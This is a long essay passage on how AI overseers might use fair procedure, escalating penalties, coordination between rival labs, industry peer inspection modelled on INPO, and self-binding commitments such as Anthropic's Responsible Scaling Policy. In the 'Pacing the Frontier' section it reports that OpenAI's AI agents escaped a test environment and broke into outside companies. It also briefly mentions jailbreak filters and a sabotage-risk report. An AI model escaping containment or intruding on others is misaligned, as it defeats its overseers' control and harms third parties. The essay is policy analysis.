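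The safest reading is that a fair procedure improves people's opinions of an AI overseer, with a smaller and less certain effect on their conduct. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* and similar introductions describe tools for measuring fairness, which an overseer might be tempted to use to make people feel heard. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* warns that any tactic that helps police gain compliance also needs moral and legal scrutiny. Companies might rate a regulator more highly than it deserved if it listened politely and changed nothing.

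### Companies that feel heard

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals. Companies don't have feelings, and the manager who attended the hearing may not control the compliance budget. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) report what they describe as the first quantitative test on organisations. In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes and introduced 31 standards covering areas such as health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors visited each home for about six and a half hours, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with staff.

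Makkai and Braithwaite tested whether homes improved more if their directors thought the process fair. They interviewed the directors after the first inspection and compared ratings from 341 homes that inspectors visited again, mostly 18 to 20 months later. A combined measure of five aspects of fairness was strongly correlated with directors' satisfaction with the regulatory system (0.54), but had no reliable link with improvement. The directors' estimates of the likelihood and severity of penalties did not predict improvement either. Inspectors' use of praise did, and each extra point on the praise scale was associated with about 0.6 more standards met.

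When Makkai and Braithwaite tested each aspect of fairness separately, one aspect, control, did predict improvement. Control meant that directors thought inspectors had let them put their point of view, taken notice of it and allowed it to influence the ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that these directors simply talked their ratings up, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly. But directors agreed with 28.5 of the 31 ratings on average, so the study offers little evidence about how companies react to decisions they think badly wrong.

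Later work also suggests that contact with the regulator matters. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave managers hypothetical cases of corporate wrongdoing and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only to managers who dealt with regulators directly. At a large AI company, the lawyers and policy staff who meet officials might come to respect them while the executives who set launch dates do not. Any goodwill that rests on one person's experience is also probably lost when that person leaves, and 103 of the 341 Australian homes changed their director between inspections.

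Resentment can spread through a company more easily than goodwill. The head of an American nursing-home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thought a fine unfair would pay it by cutting the food budget, then blame officials for what the residents lost. A developer that resented a fine could similarly take the money from its safety team and still report that it had paid in full.

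Valerie Braithwaite, a psychologist who worked on the same nursing-home project, calls people's attitudes towards a regulator motivational postures. In her later research on Australian taxpayers, she described five. Committed people believe in the system's goals, and those who capitulate accept the regulator's authority without necessarily sharing its goals. Resisters think the regulator is unfair or out to catch them. Disengaged people no longer care what it thinks, and game-players treat the law as something to shape to their own purposes. Someone can hold more than one posture at once, so a company that complains about a regulator may still accept the system.

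A fair hearing is likely to help most with resisters, whose grievance is about how the regulator treats them. Game-players may use it to look for another loophole, and the disengaged may put little effort into it. Creative compliance is close to game-playing, and a regulator will probably need penalties or better-drafted rules to stop it. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes a further danger, ritualism, in which a care home follows the required steps but loses sight of their purpose. An AI developer could do the same while attending every hearing and filing every response.

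### The Cambridge verdict

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to rule on a technology that its own experts disagreed about. Recombinant DNA work joins genetic material from different organisms, often by putting a gene from one into a bacterium. Harvard planned a laboratory for this work at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a frequent opponent of the university, learned of the plan from a newspaper. At a hearing on 23 June he asked scientists whether they ever had accidents. According to a fiftieth-anniversary article in Cambridge Day, they answered questions about "zero risk" in terms of probability, and the audience was not reassured.

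*From Controversy to Cure* recounts that Vellucci wanted a two-year halt. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, which Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes as a "good faith" measure. The council later extended it by three months. Many scientists, especially at Harvard, saw the intervention as an attack on academic freedom. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978), drawing on a book by the journalist John Lear, reports that they did not want "housewives" interfering in their work and that some of them stood to profit from that work.

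The council had also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the councillors, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had decided against a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also decided against a board of neutral scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, so it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He chose residents from different walks of life instead. His list of nine included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, an infectious disease doctor, and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. Later reports put the board at seven or eight members.

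Sullivan let the board hire scientific consultants, with his approval, and ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the new guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, with some extra conditions. Vellucci asked the council to extend the ban by another 90 days, and Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the council agreed to 30.

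On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Laboratories had to train all their staff in safety, write a manual for the city to review, and report unusual illnesses among their workers. P3 experiments had to use a weakened host organism, and riskier experiments remained illegal. Each university's safety committee had to include a city-approved resident, and a new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. The fine for a breach was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

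Vellucci lost the most, because his amendment to ban the research altogether failed. He then voted for the ordinance with the others. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he also filed an affidavit to record his strong opposition. He wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy to ask for a congressional investigation and an end to NIH funding. He came close to accepting the decision, since he let it stand and took his argument elsewhere. He gave up little by voting for the ordinance, though, because it was certain to pass.

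The best evidence that the procedure helped is that the council split 5–4 in July but voted unanimously in February. Between the votes, the board heard both camps in full and explained which safeguards it wanted and why. Its members had no careers or reputations at stake in the answer. Because the board could have said no, its approval meant more to worried residents. Elected councillors then turned its advice into law, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few volunteers.

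The scientists may have gone along for other reasons. They lost seven months, during part of which Harvard's laboratory was still only a plan, and were allowed to do nearly everything they wanted. A recommendation to ban the work would have been harder to accept, and some might have left. One councillor, Barbara Ackerman, argued that scientists who could not work in Cambridge would carry on in their basements in the next town. The rules also turned out to be "pretty easy to follow", as Robert Neer, who later led the city committee, told Cambridge Day. He added that people came to realise that similar recombination happens in nature all the time.

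Industry had its own reasons to accept the rules. In 1981 the council extended them to private firms and made those firms share the cost of enforcement staff, with only Vellucci voting against, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the original ordinance the most restrictive of its kind in the country and try to explain why biotechnology firms settled there anyway. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler says the rules gave firms, lenders and property developers enough certainty to invest in laboratories. Fair procedure isn't needed to explain why companies accept a rule that attracts lenders, although an open procedure may have made the rules stable enough to invest in.

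Neer admired the scientists who paused their work under the moratorium while the city deliberated, but he says that many residents took the pause as an admission that the work was dangerous. The public may draw the same conclusion when an AI company holds back a model out of respect for a regulator, which gives the company a reason to resist even a brief hold. An overseer could reduce that risk by saying publicly that a hold is not a finding against the model.

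### What a fair AI procedure would contain

Even if fair treatment does little to increase obedience, a fair procedure can still catch mistakes, because the regulator hears the developer's evidence before deciding. A fair procedure for release gates and orders to stop would include advance notice, a hearing, written reasons, an appeal and a review date.

Notice to the developer should state which rule applies, what the overseer suspects and what evidence it has. In June, Anthropic had only a few hours' notice. Officials who believe a model is helping attackers cannot wait weeks, so an emergency order has to come before the hearing. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results suggest that a late hearing is still better than none. To give the hearing a real chance of changing the decision, the order could lapse after, say, 30 days unless the overseer renews it with new reasons. The Cambridge council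 did something similar when it halted research for short fixed periods and had to vote again each time.

The hearing should come while the overseer can still change its decision. The nursing-home results suggest that influence is the part of fairness companies care about most, and some laboratory experiments have found that people who speak and then see nothing change can be angrier than people who were never asked. An overseer could send the developer a draft decision and publish a list of the points it accepted or rejected. But hearing only the developer would be unfair to the people who bear the risk, particularly as companies already help to draft AI laws. Cambridge also heard the research's opponents, but Cambridge Day still found the scientists' case more polished. An AI overseer might pay independent experts to argue the other side, much as Sullivan allowed his board to hire consultants.

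An overseer should give written reasons that include the standard it applied as well as its decision. In June, Anthropic could properly dispute whether a narrow jailbreak justified a recall only if the government stated its standard. The overseer should also explain what would end the hold. A nursing-home inspector in New Jersey told Makkai and Braithwaite that homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions, because the ban ended as soon as they fixed the problem. If the full explanation would help attackers, the overseer could give it to the developer in confidence and publish a shorter version.

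A developer may deny that the problem exists, so besides a chance to fix it, the developer needs a right to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Abiri would add published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual case. The hold should normally stay in force during the appeal, since a release may be irreversible, so appeals need to be quick. If an appeal takes six months and the model will be out of date in four, the developer loses even if the tribunal rules in its favor. The right to appeal may be useful even if developers rarely use it, because a regulator that expects review may take more care with its original decision.

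A review date gives people a chance to correct a rule that was sensible when written but later proves too strict or too weak. It may also help the losing side accept the rule, much as the prospect of another election does. In 1977 Cambridge gave its new committee the job of recommending changes as the federal guidelines developed. By 1993 the city had gone further. Under its *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), an amendment to the guidelines takes effect automatically if the health commissioner does not act on it within sixty days.

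The default is harder to choose for AI oversight. If a gate's rules lapse unless the overseer renews them, a company that dislikes the gate can benefit from delay or from cuts to the overseer's staff. If the rules continue unless the overseer repeals them, officials can leave a bad rule in force by doing nothing. One compromise is to keep the rule in force but require the overseer to publish the results of past holds by the review date, including how many held models proved harmless.

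## Penalties and the assurance that rivals are bound

A fair hearing seems to improve a company's opinion of its regulator more than its conduct, so overseers also threaten penalties. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the likely punishment against the gain. On that reasoning, a company that only counts costs will follow a rule when

*pF* + *L* > *G*.

*p* is again the chance that a breach is discovered, but *F* is now only the official penalty. *L* is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers, staff or affordable insurance, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

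### Eleven minutes of revenue

California's frontier AI law caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion takes in that much in about 11 minutes. If it skipped a required test to release a model two weeks early, and the early release raised its revenue by 2% over those two weeks, the breach would bring in about $36 million. The fine would take back less than 3% of that, even if the regulator caught every breach. If the regulator caught one in four, the fine alone would have to reach about $145 million to deter the company.

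A $1 million fine therefore cannot explain why a company of this size would follow a burdensome rule. If the company does follow one, either *L* is large or it is doing more than counting costs. The Australian nursing-home study gives some support to the second explanation, because expected penalties did not predict improvement.

The largest part of *L* is often the regulator's power to stop the business. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, about $250 million. That sum covered plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but made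 up at most half of one percent of the total. A much smaller fine had already failed to prevent further misconduct. An NRC account of the case records a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors in June 1986. Anthropic paid no fine in June 2026, but it lost more than two weeks of sales from two models.

Losses of customers and staff are harder to predict. Customers can punish only breaches they learn about, and many may not care that a product they like skipped a test. Staff often know about a breach before regulators do. They can resign over it, which adds to *L*, or report it, which raises *p*.

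### Escalating sanctions

A regulator that can only impose small fines or close the business has no good response to most breaches. The fines are too small to matter, and companies may doubt that officials would close them over a late report. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a series of measures in between. The regulator starts with persuasion and a warning letter, moves on to civil and then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It escalates only if the company fails to respond, and relents once the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the series as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom.

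Persuasion suits companies that would have complied anyway and might resent harsher treatment. It can also work on a company that only counts costs, because heavier penalties may follow. If a breach has a one-in-ten chance of eventually leading to a suspension that costs $1 billion, *L* rises by $100 million, nearly three times the $36 million gain. Even a $1 million fine may help deter a company that sees it as a step towards suspension.

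American AI oversight has few of these intermediate steps. In the Fable case, officials went straight from requests to export controls. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator might have ordered extra monitoring or limited the model to vetted customers while experts examined the jailbreak.

Escalation also assumes that the regulator will get another chance to act. A warning letter is useless once a company has published the weights of a dangerous model, so control over the release of such models has to start with a prohibition, and persuasion is better kept for breaches that the company can undo. Regulators who rely on friendly persuasion may also come to see things as the company does. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations.

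### When companies wait for each other

Penalties apply only to the companies a law covers, so a company willing to accept a rule may still hold back because its rivals are free to ignore it. Game theorists describe this assurance problem with a table of payoffs. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to accept a release gate, and each values the outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better.

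| | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Company refuses | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both accept, because the danger falls and neither loses ground. A company that accepts alone loses customers while its rival's models remain as dangerous as before. One that refuses alone wins those customers, but it gives up the extra safety and public trust of a common rule, which it values more. If a company thinks its rival will accept with probability *q*, accepting pays when

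4*q* + (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > ½. Two companies that both want a common gate may therefore both refuse it, because each is less than 50% sure of the other.

More rivals make the problem worse. If a company has five rivals and each is 85% likely to accept, independently of the others, the chance that all five accept is only about 44%. If a single refusal would make the arrangement fail, the company will refuse even though it thinks each rival will probably accept.

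A fine too small to deter a determined company may still sway one that was nearly willing to accept. If refusing brings an expected penalty of 0.5 whatever the rival does, accepting is the better choice once *q* exceeds 25%. Publishing evidence that rivals are complying can also sway such a company, by raising *q*.

Now suppose that a company that ignores the gate alone would capture most of the market, which raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Accepting is worth 1 + 3*q* and refusing is worth 2 + 3*q*, so refusing is better by 1 whatever the value of *q*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that was certain its rival would accept would refuse, so both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A penalty of more than 1 for refusing would make accepting the better choice for both. A selfish company can therefore have good reason to ask the government for a rule that it would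 never follow alone.

### Which game AI companies are in

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post giving his own views, he argued that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He thought it might be right for Anthropic to slow down if it could be sure the rest of the industry would too, but he did not find that plausible. He therefore supported ending the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause alone, which had persisted despite the escape clause in its earlier policy.

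The prisoner's dilemma predicts that rivals will exploit a lone pause. Karnofsky does not set out payoffs, but his denial that this is a prisoner's dilemma makes more sense if some of those rivals would also turn down a joint pause, perhaps because they think the danger is small or hope to take the lead. Such a company would rather everyone refused to pause than everyone paused, so it would not join an agreement voluntarily and only a government could bind it.

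Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". By then Altman had told reporters that pacing development as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest". If the leaders of the largest companies mean what they say, they would prefer joint restraint to a race. But their complaint that no company can risk slowing down alone fits the assurance problem as well as the prisoner's dilemma, since being the only one to accept limits is the worst outcome in both. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to see what a company did when it knew that its rivals were bound and that it could cheat without being caught.

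Whether companies face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the rule. Incident reports take little effort, and a company gains little by being the only one not to file them, so reporting looks like an assurance problem. A one-year halt to training is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that carried on alone might gain a lead that nobody could close. A company that believes it is close to such a lead also has more reason to cheat than one that is well behind.

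### Consent that depends on others

The tables leave out fairness. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied how people in several democracies responded to their governments' demands for military service. She argued that many people will comply, even when refusing would suit them better, if they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. Levi called this contingent consent. French Canadians resisted conscription in both world wars far more than English Canadians did, and she traced this partly to their belief that the federal government had broken its promises to them.

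Contingent consent can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. If a company's leaders dislike taking advantage of rivals that hold back, and this dislike lowers their payoff by 2 points, the payoff from refusing alone falls from 5 to 3 and accepting is again the better choice when *q* is above one half. But leaders who answer to shareholders may not feel free to act on that dislike, and those who do will still need good information about whether their rivals are complying.

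Companies may also distrust the government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the Trump administration spent two months restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency. A company that suspects officials of favouring its competitors will doubt that they would enforce a common rule against everyone.

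### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of rival AI companies warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace development deliberately.

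*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the GitHub user akrolsmir, includes a copy of the list of signatories saved on the day of publication. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and that xAI was conspicuously absent. It also reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

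Signing commits nobody to slow down, accept any particular inspection, or stop if their rivals stop. The signatories left open who would set the pace, what evidence would justify a slowdown and how anyone would check it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The employees also could not bind their employers, though the two companies that endorsed the request will find it harder to oppose such tools later.

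Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement for understating the danger. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or AI displacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people with very different fears sign the same request.

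Because signing was easy, the statement is weak evidence of what a company would do if a slowdown cost it billions of dollars, but it is better evidence of what the companies want from each other. Each could see that senior people at several rivals also wanted a joint mechanism, which should make it somewhat more confident that they would accept one. xAI's absence should reduce that confidence, since one large company outside the arrangement could be enough to undermine it.

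The companies also had practical reasons to ask a government for help. They cannot easily check one another's training runs, and competitors that agree to delay products may face antitrust claims, a problem that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws nevertheless urged the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework themselves, at once, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

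### How nuclear operators accepted peer inspection

American nuclear operators set up a joint inspection system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict regulation, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to a recognition that any one operator's actions affect all the others. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), expresses the same idea in its title.

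The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). Every two years, a team of about twenty people spent two weeks on site inspecting each plant. A third of them were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry but could not come from the company being inspected. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and it matched industry salaries so that its staff would know as much as the people they inspected.

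At an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others. Executives often offered to lend staff to a struggling plant, since an accident there would hurt them too. At the larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with the top grade, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

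Poor grades also cost operators money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looked at the grades and charged the best plants less. The insurer required operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left. This made *L* large and fairly certain, without any fine. Industry backing took time to develop. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

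### Peach Bottom and the regulator in reserve

Peer pressure had a limited effect at Peach Bottom. INPO told Philadelphia Electric's leaders in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later gave it a 5, the lowest grade. By 2010 that grade would trigger a shutdown, but at the time Peach Bottom kept running. Its grade improved slightly in late 1986, but essentially all its control-room operators later faced allegations that they had been inattentive or asleep at some point in the months before the plant was shut down.

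The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to close the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a different account in a January 1988 letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, which Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded to the NRC. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC. Pate's version is more believable because he had reason to claim the credit for INPO but did not. More than two years of warnings from peers and a $200,000 fine had failed before the engineers spoke up and the regulator acted.

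Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's leaders. The NRC's chairman rebuked them in September 1987, and a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate wrote that the chief operating officer afterwards described the meeting as one of the necessary hurdles. In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at head office had been held to account. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In his covering letter, Austin accepted full responsibility but insisted that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA, a local campaign group, and several other executives eventually lost their jobs.

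Peer pressure thus had most effect once the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Executives who had dismissed INPO's criticism for years now had to take it seriously, because INPO's opinion would influence the regulator. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's recommendation to rely mostly on persuasion while keeping a severe sanction available. The NRC's independence therefore matters. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure.

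INPO's secrecy is harder to defend. INPO tells the operators' chief executives and site managers a plant's grade, and tells the NRC about serious problems, but people who live near the plant cannot find out how it scored. The usual defence is that staff speak more frankly in private. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Rees and the Deepwater Horizon commission both judge INPO a success, and the commission notes that emergency reactor shutdowns have become much rarer. But regulation and technology changed over the same period, and without the grades, outsiders cannot tell how strict INPO is or how much of the improvement it caused.

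### Whether AI companies could copy INPO

AI companies have some of the same reasons as power companies to police each other. An accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them, and the Hugging Face breach alarmed people throughout the industry. But power companies mostly served separate territories, so an engineer on loan to another plant revealed little that a competitor could use. An AI engineer who inspected a rival's laboratory might see its most valuable secrets, so the inspectors would probably have to be outside evaluators working under managed access. AI companies also have no common insurer that could make membership a condition of cover, and they do not need a federal licence to release a model.

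An AI body that also lobbied for its members would face pressure to set standards that its least careful member could meet. The American Petroleum Institute faced the same pressure, because it lobbied for oil companies and also wrote safety standards that the government adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, wanted an INPO-like body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

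A domestic body would still not bind foreign rivals. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China, whose openly released models are catching up, take the lead. Even a company that trusted every American competitor might refuse to pause unless a treaty also bound Chinese developers and let inspectors check their compliance.

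## Rules that AI companies set for themselves

A company that cannot rely on its rivals or on a treaty can still limit its own conduct. Published safety frameworks are attempts to do so. The effect of such a promise depends on how hard it would be for the company to withdraw it.

### Why anyone binds themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain self-binding, in which people act now to make a particular later choice more likely. He required the act to set something in motion in the outside world, as the ropes and the crew's plugged ears do, so a private resolution to stay aboard would not count.

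An AI company can foresee that when a model is nearly finished and a rival is about to launch, its staff will find reasons to think the model safe enough. They can judge more calmly a year earlier, when a strict rule would not yet delay a launch.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up options can also be useful because it changes what other people do. Few people would lend a company money or sign a contract with it if they could not sue it. Similarly, if a developer clearly could not release an unsafe model, its rivals would have less reason to rush, and the developer might find it easier to recruit cautious researchers.

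Elster argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or successors. The founders of an AI company may likewise want to bind investors or later executives, who may care less about safety than the founders do.

Ulysses could not untie himself, but a company can usually amend its own policy. Amending it still has a price. Let *c* again be what following the rule costs the company, here by pausing, and *b* the benefit it sees in doing so. Suppose that dropping the rule would cost it *K* in embarrassment, resignations and lost trust. If *b* is larger than *c*, the company would pause without any rule. If *c* is larger than *b* + *K*, it will drop the rule. The rule therefore changes what the company does only when

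*b* < *c* < *b* + *K*.

If *b* is $200 million and *K* is $300 million, the rule matters only for pauses that cost between $200 million and $500 million. As a company's revenue grows, each week of delay costs more, so the rule will stop working unless *K* grows too.

### How the if-then commitments worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the post that introduced the third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, expecting to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

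If tests suggested that a new model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to delay the model until it had filters to block such requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

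Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low, though it had no proof that they were dangerous. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company accepted the burden of these safeguards while the risk was in doubt, as a cautious rule should require. But the burden was moderate, and the company says it could meet the standard at reasonable cost.

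Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it took effect. Earlier versions did not require ASL-3 security to stop theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The reasoning is plausible, but narrowing a standard just as it starts to apply invites suspicion that the company could not meet the original.

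### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The most detailed inside account comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and so is not neutral. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he assesses the old policy and defends his decision to replace it.

Karnofsky thinks the clearest success of Anthropic's policy was making its models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide who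 deserved an exemption, and persuade partner companies that sell the models to run the same filters. Many of them had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by leadership gave them a common reason to cooperate, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer followed decisions across departments.

In 2025 the company also wrote a public report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. When someone later proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This small burden, which Karnofsky considers useful, is an example of *K*.

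He is unsure whether this form of protection deserved so much effort. A commenter on his post is harsher, estimating that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak any model, which would barely slow someone serious about building a weapon. The commenter admits to spending only about five hours on the question. The policy evidently led staff to act, but neither opinion is enough to show how much safer the public became.

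Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data can leave its systems. But he worries that this drew effort away from less glamorous measures that would protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed it had to protect against even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

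### Pressure on the person holding the thermometer

Anthropic staff generally understood the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against hackers backed by governments. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

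He says this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. His account suggests that a company has a third option besides pausing or dropping the rule, which is to conclude that the rule does not yet apply. Suppose this costs the company *J* in effort and lost credibility. The rule then works only while *c* is below *b* plus the smaller of *K* and *J*. If *J* is $50 million, the rule in the earlier example affects only pauses that cost between $200 million and $250 million. When tests give ambiguous results, *J* is probably small, because nobody can prove that the company judged wrongly. Anthropic says its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

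Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though he felt the pressure. The public record contains one close call. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the threshold with a higher one and dropping a promise to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risks of such models. It had by then published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it had done some of what the old threshold would have required. But the sequence shows that a threshold offers little protection if the company can move it when a model gets close.

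Rules that staff find unreasonable cause another kind of distortion. Karnofsky warns that people may work hard to meet the letter of such a rule and lose sight of its spirit. This is creative compliance, and it can happen without bad faith. For example, an engineer who thinks a test is pointless may run it carelessly and report the result accurately. Karnofsky also fears that safety staff will spend their time on compliance instead of more useful work, and that colleagues will come to dislike safety rules in general.

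Karnofsky proposes setting targets that are "ambitious but achievable". He argues that a runner goes faster by chasing a personal best than by chasing a world record. When his team wrote the goals in Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, it asked whose help each goal would need and whether those people thought it feasible. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff well enough, even without the threat of a halt to training.

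The results so far are mixed. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, but finished in October 2026. It had met two earlier, easier goals by early April, about five weeks after the new policy took effect, by completing an internal report and launching some security research projects. Because the company sets its own targets and grades its own progress, it can make the targets too easy.

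### The end of the implied promise to pause

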